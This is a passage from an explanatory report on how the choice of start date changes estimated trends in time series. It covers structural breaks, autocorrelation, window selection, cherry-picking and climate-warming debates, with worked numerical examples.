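# How the Start Date of a Time Series Changes Its Trend Estimate, and What Structural-Break and Subsample Methods Can Do About It

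## What is a trend, and why does its estimate depend on a window of dates?

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive dates, such as the world's average temperature each year, a country's output each quarter, or the best AI model's score at each new release. Its trend is its long-run direction, apart from short-lived ups and downs. People estimate trends mostly to extrapolate them or to argue that something has sped up or slowed down. In both cases, the result depends on the date at which the estimate begins, a choice that often gets no discussion. Moving that date by a few years can make the estimated trend grow, shrink or change sign, even though the measurements stay the same.

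There is no official definition of a trend. A digest from the CFA Institute (2011), a professional body for investment analysts, describes a review of the major econometrics textbooks that found no generally accepted definition, even though analysts looking at the same chart often agree that it has a trend. Course notes from the Freie Universität Berlin count any long-term rise or fall as a trend, but most of the difficulty is in deciding how long "long-term" is. In this report, a *trend estimate* is the fitted average rate of change of a series over a stated span of dates, and the *window* is that span, from its start date to its end date.

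### Lines, logarithms and doubling times

The standard way to estimate a trend is to fit a straight line by least squares. Each observation is y = a + bt + u, where t is the date, a + bt is the line, and u is the observation's distance above or below it. The fitted a and b are the values that minimize the sum of the squared distances, and the slope b is the trend estimate. The u term is called noise, though it can include real events, such as a hot year or a recession, that aren't part of the long-run direction.

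Fitting a line on the wrong scale can make the trend estimate depend on the start date even when the process is steady. Suppose a quantity doubles every year: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. A line fitted to the first three values has a slope of 1.5 a year, and a line fitted to the last three has a slope of 12. On natural logarithms both slopes are 0.69, because logarithms turn equal ratios into equal steps. Analysts therefore fit the line to the logarithm of any series that grows by compounding. Logarithms are the wrong scale for a quantity that adds a fixed amount each year. A series of 10, 20, 30, 40 has growth rates of 100%, 50% and 33%, so on a log scale it appears to slow down.

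The World Bank's *Methodologies* page describes fitting a line to the logarithms of the annual values, taking the slope b, and reporting e^b − 1 as the average annual growth rate. The page cautions that this average need not match the actual growth between any two periods. For a few indicators, notably population and the labour force, the Bank instead computes growth from the first and last values alone. This method is simpler, but an unusual value at either end directly affects the result.

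A constant growth rate also implies a constant doubling time, which is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by b. A quantity that doubles every 7 months doubles 12/7 times a year, so it grows 2^(12/7)-fold, or about 3.3-fold, each year. One that doubles every 3.5 months grows 2^(12/3.5)-fold, or about 10.8-fold, which people usually round to 10-fold. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. After two years, the slower series has grown about 11-fold and the faster one about 116-fold.

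### Why two start dates give two answers

Two analysts who apply the same method to the same series but start at different dates can get different trend estimates. This can happen because the early observations are noisy, because the process itself changed, or because someone changed how the series is measured or what it is measured on. Noise is a reason to use a longer window, while a real change in the process is a reason to use a shorter one. If the measurement changed, the early data may not belong in the estimate at all.

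Short-term noise in global temperature can change its estimated trend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimated in *SPM.1.1. Observed changes in the climate system* that warming was 0.12 °C per decade over 1951–2012 but only 0.05 °C per decade over 1998–2012. The shorter window starts with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperature for about a year. A hot first year raises the left end of the trend line and makes it flatter.

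Moving the window by even one year can change the trend estimate a lot. *Technical Summary* (Stocker, Qin and colleagues, 2013) gives 15-year trends of 0.13, 0.14 and 0.07 °C per decade for windows starting in 1995, 1996 and 1997. Moving the start from 1996 to 1997 halved the rate. But the 90% uncertainty ranges for those two windows, 0.03 to 0.24 and −0.02 to 0.18, mostly overlap, so the estimates don't really contradict each other. Only the second range includes zero, which a careless reader could easily mistake for a difference between "warming" and "no warming".

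In other cases, the estimates differ because the trend itself changed. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) presents evidence that the growth rate of postwar US output changed in the first quarter of 1973, the year of the first oil crisis. The date is uncertain, since one variant of the analysis puts the change in 1966. If the growth rate did change in 1973, a rate fitted from 1950 combines the periods before and after the change, while one fitted from 1975 describes only the later period. Neither estimate is wrong, because they measure growth over different periods. *Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series* (Abdikhadir and Chong, 2025) finds changes of this kind in US retail sales at the global financial crisis and the COVID-19 downturn, using data from 2004 to 2025.

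Changes in measurement are the most troublesome of the three, because they can look exactly like real change in the data. EM-DAT, an international database of disasters, shows a steep rise in recorded disasters from the 1960s on. That rise coincides with the creation of an office that began compiling disaster data in 1973, followed by satellites, personal computers and the web. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* attributes the dominant trend to better recording and strongly recommends leaving data from before 2000 out of any trend analysis. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* also attributes part of the increase to reporting bias.

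A trend estimate can change severalfold with the start date. *Drift Inference for Unit-Root Galton-Watson Processes with Immigration* (2026) estimates the average yearly increase in the number of recorded global floods from four start dates to 2024. The increase is 0.7 floods a year from 1900, 3.0 from 1950, 4.2 from 1980 and 2.1 from 2000. A different weighting of the same data gives lower estimates, but the 1980 start still gives the highest, and the 2000 start gives half as much. Someone who wanted an alarming estimate could therefore choose 1980 and truthfully say that they had excluded the unreliable early records.

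Estimates of AI progress have a similar problem. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-scored 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Starting the trend in 2024 shortens it further, to 89 days. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper by lowering its early end and raising its later end. METR describes the result as 20% more rapid progress, but that is about how much the doubling time shrank; the growth rate rose by 26%.

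METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, staying at 196 days. But METR did not re-score GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so only windows that start before 2023 mix old measurements with new ones.

### Level shifts and slope changes

Statisticians call a lasting change in a process a structural break. The break can be a *level shift*, where the series jumps once and then continues with the same slope as before, or a *slope change*, where the series starts to grow at a different rate. On a log scale, a level shift means that the original values are multiplied by a constant factor from the break onward, and a slope change means that their percentage growth rate changes.

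Here is a ten-year series with a level shift. It rises by 1 a year, except for a jump between years 5 and 6:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15

And here is one with a slope change. It rises by 1 a year up to year 5 and by 3 a year from then on:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20

Neither contains any noise. The table gives the least-squares slope for windows that all end in year 10.

| Start year | Slope, level-shift series | Slope, slope-change series |
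|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The level-shift series grows by 1 a year both before and after its jump, but every window that spans the jump gives an estimate far from 1. In the slope-change series, the estimate rises steadily towards 3 as later start dates exclude more of the years before the change. Only the slope-change series accelerates, but the estimates in both columns rise over the first three start years, so an analyst who tried only those years could mistakenly report that both series are accelerating.

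In the slope-change series, the two lines meet at the break, which makes it a *hinge*. Abdikhadir and Chong require their fitted lines to join, partly because this makes the result easier to read. But joined lines cannot represent a jump, so a hinge fit tends to show a true level shift as a stretch of unusually fast growth.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that stay

The deviations from a line are rarely independent. Warm years tend to follow warm years, and a boom usually lasts several quarters. *Autocorrelation* is this tendency of one period's deviation to persist into the next. In the simplest model, each deviation equals some fraction ρ of the previous one plus a new shock. With ρ = 0.5, a shock of 8 leaves a deviation of 4 in the next period, then 2, then 1, as the series returns to its line.

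Autocorrelation makes the start date matter more. A window that opens in the middle of a run of high values begins with several high observations, which all lower the estimated slope. Autocorrelation also makes the ordinary error bars too narrow, because the textbook formula treats the observations as independent.

If ρ is 1, the shock of 8 never fades, and the series has a *unit root*. The standard example is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Such a series may still drift upwards on average, but it doesn't return to a fixed line, because each shock shifts its whole future path. Least squares will still fit a line to it. That line can look convincing even if the random walk has no drift, and a different start date can give a quite different line.

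Economists have argued for decades about which description fits their data. As Abdikhadir and Chong recount, Nelson and Plosser reported in 1982 that most macroeconomic series behave as if they had unit roots. Perron replied in 1989 that many of them return to a line if the line is allowed to break at the crash of 1929 and the oil crisis of 1973. An unmodelled break leaves long runs of deviations on one side of the line, which look just like shocks that never fade. Abdikhadir and Chong side with Perron, but their own forecasting comparison doesn't settle the matter, because their broken-line model was about as accurate as the leading models with wandering trends.

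The flood counts suggest that even this classification can depend on the window. *Drift Inference for Unit-Root Galton-Watson Processes with Immigration* estimates the carry-over from one year's count to the next at 1.008 for the record from 1900, almost exactly a unit root, and at 0.390 for the record from 2000. Improving coverage over the decades probably explains much of the apparent persistence in the long record. But the short record has only 25 annual counts, and short samples tend to understate persistence.

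### Long windows and short ones

Starting a window early risks averaging over different regimes. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives a simple example of a series of 500 observations whose mean changes after the 250th. A window of the last 250 observations estimates the new mean, while a window of all 500 estimates the midpoint between the old and new means, which describes neither period. More observations in each half would only make the estimate of the midpoint more precise.

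A later start date can exclude data from before a break, but it leaves fewer observations, which makes the trend estimate less certain. The IPCC's uncertainty range for the temperature trend is 0.06 °C per decade wide for the 62 years from 1951 and 0.20 °C per decade wide for the 15 years from 1998. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) analyzes this trade-off for forecasts from a regression with a single break. Under its simplifying assumptions, extending the window further back past the break can only increase the squared bias, but it also reduces the variance of the forecast error if the old data are no noisier than the new. The best forecast may therefore use some data from before the break, especially when the break is small or recent. Small and recent breaks are also the hardest to detect.

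Trend estimates from short windows also vary so widely with the start date that an analyst can usually find one to suit a conclusion. Significance tests don't prevent this. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026), the number of temperature datasets with a statistically significant acceleration depends on the start year. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that repeating a forecasting test over several window sizes invites data snooping: searching through many versions of an analysis and treating the best one as if it were the only one. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. The chance is lower for overlapping windows because they share most of their data. How much lower depends on how many windows the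 analyst tried, and published estimates often omit this number.

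## How far can moving the start date change a slope?

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the observations, so a little algebra is enough to find out how much any one of them matters. Take n equally spaced observations, numbered from 1 to n, with the middle of the window at m = (n + 1)/2. The slope per step is

b = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = 12(i − m) / (n(n² − 1)).

The weights are negative in the first half of the window and positive in the second half, and their magnitude is largest at the two ends. With ten observations, they run from −0.055 for the first, through −0.006 and +0.006 for the middle two, to +0.055 for the last. An unusual value therefore affects the slope most when it falls at the start or end of the window, and hardly at all when it falls in the middle.

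### The first observation

The first observation (i = 1) has a weight of −6/(n(n + 1)), so if it is too high by d, the slope is too low by 6d/(n(n + 1)). For d = 1, the error is 0.2 with five observations, 0.055 with ten and 0.0024 with fifty. Doubling the length of the window cuts the error to about a quarter.

The other observations are noisy too. If their deviations from the line are independent, with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope (its typical error from noise) is σ√(12/(n(n² − 1))), or roughly 3.5σ/n^1.5. Doubling the window therefore makes the slope about 2.8 times as precise. The blog post *Cranberry picking short-term temperature trends* (2017) points out that a 10-year trend is 32 times as uncertain as a 100-year trend, while a 10-year average is only about 3 times as uncertain as a 100-year average. For satellite temperatures, which typically vary by 0.14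 °C from year to year around their long-term path, the post puts the uncertainty of a 10-year trend at ±3 °C per century.

A longer window also reduces the first observation's effect on the slope relative to the slope's standard error. A first value that is too high by two standard deviations of the noise lowers the slope by about one standard error with ten observations, but by only a third of a standard error with a hundred.

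In a short window, one observation can change the sign of the slope. Here is a series of ten:

10, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4

The series 10, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 has a least-squares slope of −0.07 per step. Without the first value, the slope is +0.50. The last nine values lie exactly on a line that, extended back one step, passes through −0.5, so the first value is 10.5 above it. In a series of n evenly spaced values, a first value that is d above the line fitted to the rest lowers the slope by 6d/(n(n + 1)). Here that is 6 × 10.5/110 = 0.57, and 0.50 − 0.57 = −0.07.

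The first observation can reverse the sign of a slope only if it is off by more than n(n + 1)/6 steps' worth of growth, where n is the number of observations in the window. That is 5 steps for five observations, about 18 for ten and 70 for twenty. The example only just passes this threshold, so continuing the series for one more step, to 4.5, would make the slope from the original start date slightly positive.

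### A change of slope inside the window

The slope is also a weighted average of the changes from each observation to the next. Raising the change between observations k and k + 1 by 1 raises every later observation by 1, so the weight on that change is the sum of the later observations' weights, which is 6k(n − k)/(n(n² − 1)). The weights on the changes add up to 1 and follow a parabola that peaks in the middle of the window. With ten observations, the middle change has a weight of 0.152, and the first and last changes each have a weight of 0.055.

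A jump therefore distorts the slope most when it falls in the middle of the window. The level-shift series in the previous section grew by 1 a year, with an extra jump of 5 halfway through. Its fitted slope over all ten years is 1 + 5 × 0.152 = 1.76, as shown in that section's table.

The same weights show what happens when one line spans a lasting slope change. Suppose the series grows at rate b1 for a fraction L of the window and at rate b2 for the rest, with no jump between them. Rescale the window to run from 0 to 1. If the observations are frequent, the weight on growth at point x is 6x(1 − x). The total weight on the later period is the area under this curve from L to 1, which is 1 − 3L² + 2L³, or (1 − L)²(1 + 2L). The fitted slope is therefore

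b = b1 + (b2 − b1)(1 − L)²(1 + 2L).

The example in the table is a ten-year series that grows by 1 a year until year 8 and by 2 a year after that. Every window ends in year 10. The last column divides the total growth in each window by the number of years in it.

| Start year | Share of window before the hinge (L) | Fitted slope | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
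| 5 | 0.60 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

(With only one reading a year, the first two fitted slopes would be 1.13 and 1.37.) The series has grown at the faster rate for a fifth of the full window, but the fitted slope reflects only a tenth of the increase in the growth rate. If the faster period were the last tenth of the window, the fitted slope would reflect less than 3% of the increase. A long-run trend line is therefore a poor way to detect a recent change, so an unchanged trend estimate is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

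The formula is symmetric, so a short stretch of old data at the start of the window has little effect on the slope. If the first tenth of the window comes from before the hinge, it moves the estimated slope less than 3% of the way from the new rate to the old one. Dropping that tenth would make the standard error 17% larger. This is an example of the trade-off that Pesaran and Timmermann analyzed, and here keeping the old data will often be the better choice.

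When the two slopes have opposite signs, the start date can determine the sign of the estimate even without noise. If a series falls by 1 a year and then rises by 2 a year, the fitted slope is negative whenever more than about 61% of the window lies before the turn.

### Growth rates from two endpoints

The World Bank defines two versions of the endpoint growth rate, which uses only the first and last observations. The exponential rate assumes continuous growth and equals ln(last/first) divided by the number of periods. The geometric rate assumes growth compounds once per period. A quantity that doubles in ten years has an exponential rate of 6.9% a year and a geometric rate of 7.2%.

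On a log scale, the exponential rate is the average of the period-to-period changes, with equal rather than parabolic weights. When the changes are added up, each intermediate observation cancels because it enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The rate is therefore (yₙ − y₁)/(n − 1), so an error of d in the first observation changes the estimate by d/(n − 1).

With three observations, the least-squares slope equals the endpoint rate (the average change per step), because the middle observation has no weight. With ten, the endpoint rate is about twice as sensitive to the first observation as the least-squares slope is, and with fifty, almost nine times. In the sign-flip series, the endpoint rate is −0.67, much further from +0.50 than the least-squares slope of −0.07.

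The endpoint rate correctly measures how much the quantity grew between two dates. It is misleading as an estimate of an underlying rate, especially if either date fell in a boom year or a recession.

### When shocks persist

How well the endpoint rate estimates the trend depends on how long shocks last. *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors* (Canjels and Watson, 1994) compares it with least squares when shocks fade and when they persist. The error of the endpoint rate is the last deviation from the trend minus the first, divided by the number of steps. If shocks fade, this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the window, while the error of the fitted slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the length raised to the power 1.5, so least squares is much more accurate in long samples.

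If the series has a unit root, the ranking reverses. The trend is then the *drift*, the expected step of the random walk. Each step is the drift plus a new shock, so the natural estimate is the average observed step. This is the endpoint rate, the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps. Canjels and Watson show that in large samples no estimator does better, and that least squares needs a window about 20% longer to match it. The intermediate values add no further information about the drift because the last value already includes every shock along the way. The best estimate therefore depends on only two observations, and moving the start date replaces one of them.

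The standard error of the drift is the standard deviation of one step divided by the square root of the number of steps. If output grows by 2% a year on average, with permanent yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 3%, ten years of data give a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. An estimate of 2% would then have a 95% range of roughly 0.1% to 3.9%. Forty years of data would only halve the width of that range.

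Ordinary standard errors understate this uncertainty. With autocorrelation ρ, the true standard error in a long window is √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times the ordinary one. For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 1.7, and a 95% confidence interval based on the ordinary standard error contains the true slope only about 74% of the time. For ρ = 0.9 the factor is 4.4, and the interval contains it only about 35% of the time.

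With a unit root, the ordinary calculation fails. The usual test divides the slope by its standard error to get a *t-statistic*, and calls the trend significant at the 5% level if the t-statistic is beyond about ±2. Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, examine lines fitted to a random walk with no drift. The t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of observations, so more data make a false finding more likely. The slope is typically about 12 ordinary standard errors from zero in a walk of 100 points, and about 24 in a walk of 400. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* finds that the line accounts for about 44% of the variation in such a walk, whatever its length, so the fit also looks respectable.

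One partial remedy is a standard error that allows for autocorrelation across a fixed share of the whole sample. Phillips and colleagues show that, used with its own critical values, it can keep false findings at the intended rate for a straight-line trend. Another is to estimate ρ, subtract that fraction of the previous observation from each one, and fit the line to what is left. The first observation has no predecessor, so the Cochrane–Orcutt method discards it, while the Prais–Winsten method rescales it and keeps it. Canjels and Watson find that Cochrane–Orcutt performs very poorly when shocks are persistent. In their unit-root example, its probability of a large error is about 20%, against 5% for Prais–Winsten, which they recommend for most applied work. When they estimated postwar growth in output per person for 128 countries, even suitable methods left a wide range of possible growth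 rates for most of them.

In some series, common among river flow and climate records, the effects of shocks fade over decades, too slowly for a single ρ to describe. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, simulated this persistence and found that tests that ignore it greatly overstate the significance of trends. They suggest that for poorly understood systems it may be better to admit that statistical significance is meaningless. That goes rather far, but the warning is fair for records too short to show how long the effects of shocks last.

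### Starting far from the line

Econometricians call a trend test "robust" if it is valid whether the shocks fade or have a unit root. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009), in *The Impact of the Initial Condition on Robust Tests for a Linear Trend*, show that these tests have a weakness involving the *initial condition*, which is how far the first observation lies from the trend line. Earlier work had assumed that this distance was negligible.

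Economists like to start their data just after a major disruption, such as the Second World War or the oil shocks of the 1970s, to avoid mixing two regimes. But a series may well be far from its long-run path just after a disruption, and starting there can distort the estimated slope.

Harvey and his co-authors simulated the large-sample behaviour of the trend tests 50,000 times per setting, with first observations up to six standard deviations above or below the trend line. They set the tests to find a trend where none existed 5% of the time. When the first observation was far from the line, the false-positive rate reached about 40% for one test and about 50% for another. A third test never exceeded 5%, but it often missed real trends.

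It also matters whether the first observation is above or below the trend line. If the true trend is upward, a low first observation makes it look steeper and a high one makes it look flatter. In one setting, a test detected the trend almost every time when the first observation was six standard deviations below the line, and almost never when it was above the line. With an exact unit root, the problem disappears because the series has no fixed line to return to.

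Removing the first observation helped in the sign-flip series because the 10 was an isolated error and the next value was back on the line. It doesn't help when a deviation is persistent, because the deviation carries over to the next observation. With ρ = 0.9, about 21% of it remains after 15 steps. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the first 15% of the sample. This sharply reduced false findings. It also made the chance of detecting a real trend depend much less on the initial condition for two of the three tests, but the third still missed too many weak trends.

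Dropping the early data loses some power when the first observation was close to the line all along. To limit this loss, the paper proposes fitting a line to the last 85% of the sample and measuring how far the first observation lies from it. If the distance is more than two standard deviations, the analyst drops the early data, and otherwise keeps everything. The 15% left out of the fit and the cutoff of two are practical choices, not necessarily optimal ones. But the rule has an advantage over choosing a start date by eye, because the analyst can commit to the rule before seeing which trend it will produce.

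### Searching for the best start date

The problems so far arise even when the analyst picks a start date without regard to the result. They get worse when the analyst tries several and keeps the one with the most impressive result. A small simulation can show this. Each run draws 30 independent random numbers, so the series has no underlying trend or autocorrelation. It then fits a line to all 30, to the last 29, and so on down to the last 10, which gives 21 start dates and 21 t-statistics, and keeps the t-statistic furthest from zero. The simulation repeats this for thousands of new series.

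If the size of the noise is known, a start date fixed in advance gives a t-statistic beyond ±1.96 in 5% of these trendless series. By a standard approximation, the largest of the 21 t-statistics is beyond ±1.96 in about 28% of them. In each of those series, an analyst could report a "significant" trend with a correctly calculated t-statistic. Bringing the rate back to 5% would require a threshold of about 2.7.

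Tests on overlapping windows are less likely to produce at least one false positive than the same number of independent tests, because their slopes are correlated. For N independent tests, each with a nominal error rate of α, that probability is 1 − (1 − α)^N, as *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) proves. This formula gives the 64% for 20 tests in the previous section. For two windows that end on the same date, the correlation between the slopes is roughly the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, raised to the power 1.5. It is 0.95 for windows of 29 and 30 observations but only 0.19 for windows of 10 and 30. Together, the 21 overlapping tests are about as likely to produce a false positive as six or seven independent ones.

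Searching for an extreme slope, rather than an extreme t-statistic, favours short windows because their slopes vary most. *Cranberry picking short-term temperature trends* describes a simulation of this kind, also with 30 random values and windows of at least 10. Half the trends in such data should be negative, but picking the lowest trend in each series gave a negative one 88% of the time, and 96% of the time when the window could also end one or two years early. In a series with a real upward trend, the same search would nearly always find a recent period with slower growth than the long-run trend.

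Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, applied this reasoning to a supposed slowdown in global warming between 2001 and 2014. They generated 10,000 artificial temperature series with steady warming and random noise, both matched to the data for 1972–2000. For HadCRUT4, the dataset with the lowest recent warming, the chance that one randomly chosen 14-year window would have a trend as low as the one observed was under 2%. The chance of at least one such window somewhere in 43 years was 31%. For another dataset, GISTEMP, the two figures were under 10% and 73%. The larger figures are the relevant ones, because people had singled out 2001–2014 for its low trend. Even these are probably too small, because the simulation fixed the window length at 14 years, which was also chosen after seeing the data.

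Publishing the results for every start date makes this kind of selection visible. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* reports them for six start years and five datasets. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no acceleration, can change erratically with the start year. For ERA5 it is 0.017 from 1970, 0.393 from 1975 and 0.018 from 1980. All five datasets show significant acceleration from 1955 and from 1960 but, as the paper notes, those windows include the mid-century years of little warming, so the test may be detecting the speed-up that followed them rather than anything recent.

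## Which well-known trends have changed with the start date?

Climate scientists have had two disputes over trends that change with the start date. In the 2010s they argued over whether global warming had paused after 1998, and in the 2020s over whether it had sped up. Economists have argued for much longer over whether commodities get cheaper relative to manufactured goods.

### Did warming pause after 1998?

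The IPCC's estimate of the warming trend for 1998–2012 was less than half its estimate for 1951–2012, and the difference became known as the "pause" or "hiatus". Risbey (2018) counts more than two hundred articles on the pause, which define it in various ways. Warming didn't stop in any of the main datasets. In *Change points of global temperature*, Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015) report that trends starting in 1998 or 2001 were still positive, though below the long-run rate of 0.16 ± 0.02 °C per decade since 1970.

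Rahmstorf and colleagues compared two versions of the slowdown with the decades before it. The table gives the trend for each period, in °C per decade, in HadCRUT4 and GISTEMP, two of the main temperature datasets.

| Window | HadCRUT4 | GISTEMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1999 | 0.177 | 0.179 |
| 2000–2012 | 0.056 | 0.103 |
| 1972–2000 | 0.172 | 0.173 |
| 2001–2014 | 0.030 | 0.074 |

The two datasets show nearly the same trend for the earlier period. Their trends differ for the later period, largely because HadCRUT4 left out parts of the Arctic, which was warming two to three times as fast as the globe. But the later trend is much lower than the earlier one in both datasets.

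The simulations of steady warming described in the previous section often contained a 13-year stretch that warmed as slowly as 2000–2012. At least one such stretch appeared in 65% of the simulations based on HadCRUT4 and 96% of those based on GISTEMP. So even with steady warming, a stretch this slow was to be expected in GISTEMP.

Many analyses also fitted separate lines to the years before and after the supposed slowdown, without making them meet. The second line can then begin with an upward jump, which accounts for warming that would otherwise have made the line steeper. A fair test has to count the jump as an extra free parameter. When Rahmstorf and colleagues did this for a break in 2001, the p-value was 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.30 for the dataset of the US agency NOAA, even before adjusting for how the date was chosen. When the lines were made to meet, a change of slope didn't reach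 80% confidence in any of five datasets.

Cahill and colleagues estimated the break dates from the data. They fitted connected straight lines, reasoning that the oceans hold too much heat for global temperature to jump, and assumed beforehand that every possible date was equally likely. They chose the number of breaks using a criterion that balances closeness of fit against complexity. In all four datasets this gave three breaks, in about 1912, 1940 and 1970. For HadCRUT4 the trend was 0.13 ± 0.04 °C per decade from 1912 to 1940, −0.03 ± 0.04 from 1940 to 1970, and 0.17 ± 0.03 after that. They could not find a fourth break, and forcing one at 1998 or 2001 hardly changed the fitted line.

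A method can also miss a break if too few years follow it. To check this, Cahill and colleagues made 100 artificial records in which warming stopped completely in 1998, and their method found the extra break in 92 of them. This is good evidence against a complete halt but much weaker evidence against a partial slowdown, which would have been harder to detect. Rahmstorf and colleagues acknowledge that small changes may have gone unnoticed.

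### Has warming sped up since about 2013?

The years 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a heat record in most datasets, and journalists began to ask whether warming was accelerating. Applying the same standard to data up to 2016, Rahmstorf and colleagues still found no break after 1980 and estimated the current trend at 0.17 to 0.19 °C per decade. They added that later data might show that an acceleration had begun around 2014.

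Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, also found no break after the 1970s, using data to 2023, then the hottest year on record. In HadCRUT, the best candidate for a break since 1970 was 2012, with warming of 0.19 °C per decade before it and 0.29 °C after it. The increase was only 1.5 times its standard error. Because they had searched for the break date, the increase had to be 3.1 times its standard error to be statistically significant. It would have fallen short even if they had known the date beforehand, when the threshold would have been 2.0.

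To pass the stricter threshold, the slope after 2012 would have needed to reach 0.39, more than twice the earlier slope. Beaulieu and colleagues estimated that an increase of about 40% from 2012 would not be detectable until 2040, so their result was compatible with a substantial acceleration. They also showed that an analyst could easily get the opposite result by ignoring autocorrelation and letting the fitted line jump, which produced additional breaks around 2000 and 2012.

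Reducing the noise is another way to make a break detectable. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), Foster and Rahmstorf estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun had affected global temperature, and subtracted these effects. They drew a smooth curve through the temperatures and measured how deviations from it followed each factor after a delay of some months. Then they removed the estimated effects, redrew the curve and repeated the process until the estimates stabilized.

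In the raw data to 2024, they found no significant acceleration. In the adjusted data, they found a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five datasets. The slope after the break was between 0.34 and 0.42 °C per decade, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05. Without the very hot years 2023 and 2024, the result reached 95% confidence in only two of the five datasets.

The main objection is that the significance tests ignore uncertainty in the adjustment, since nobody can separate natural variability from the underlying warming exactly. Lenssen (2026) makes this point in *How robust is our accelerometer?* but calls the methods generally sound. Foster and Rahmstorf themselves say that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain in the adjusted data.

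Estimating the natural effects and the trend in one step answers part of the objection, because uncertainty about the size of those effects then carries over into the test. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* does this for El Niño and the sun. In a single test on 1970–2025, acceleration is significant in all five datasets. The paper also estimates when someone who repeated the test every month from 1990 would first have detected acceleration. After a correction for the 432 repetitions, the date is July 2023 for NOAA, September 2023 for GISTEMP and July 2024 for the European dataset ERA5, while acceleration is not yet detected in HadCRUT or Berkeley Earth. Without the correction, the three dates would have been six to seven and a half years earlier. If the natural factors are left out of the model, no month in any dataset passes the corrected test.

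This approach still assumes that the El Niño index captures all of El Niño's effect on global temperature. Tests on the raw data don't need that assumption, and with one more year of data their result is close to the significance threshold. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, averaged six datasets to 2025 and fitted two joined lines. The slope was 0.18 °C per decade (0.15 to 0.20) from 1970 to 2012 and 0.35 (0.26 to 0.45) from 2012 to 2025. The p-value, adjusted for the search over break dates, was 0.06. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 across the individual datasets, and fell below 0.001 when the model included El Niño, volcanoes and the sun.

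Jin and Pu reported that warming has accelerated, with a trend of 0.40 °C per decade for 2011–2025 against 0.20 for 1971–2025. Hausfather also thinks warming has accelerated, but his article mainly criticizes their paper. They tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015, chose the one with the largest contrast, and fitted lines that didn't meet. The later line starts 0.11 °C below the end of the earlier one, which makes it steeper. Joining the lines at 2010 reduces the recent slope to 0.32. Choosing the year for its result and leaving the lines unjoined are the same mistakes that had produced the "pause", where they made recent warming look slower. When Hausfather applied the procedure to 5,000 artificial records with a constant trend, it detected a significant acceleration in 22% to 34% of them, instead of the intended 5%.

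The evidence for some acceleration is now fairly strong. Acceleration is also expected on physical grounds, because air pollution that cools the planet has fallen substantially. The current rate of warming is less certain. Foster and Rahmstorf estimate 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade using joined lines, while a steadily steepening curve fitted to the same adjusted data gives only 0.25 to 0.29. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* cites two other estimates, both of 0.27.

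It is also unclear whether warming sped up abruptly in 2013 or 2014. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* proves that, with enough data, a break test will report a break in a series that accelerates smoothly. The acceleration may also have begun at different times in different regions. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) finds that it becomes detectable in some regions, especially at high latitudes, before it does in the global average.

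### Do commodities get cheaper relative to manufactures?

In 1950 the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer separately argued that the prices of primary commodities, such as coffee, cotton and copper, tend to fall relative to those of manufactured goods. One reason they gave was that people spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials as they get richer. If this Prebisch–Singer hypothesis is right, a country that exports only commodities has to sell more and more of them to buy the same machines, which is an argument for building up its own industry.

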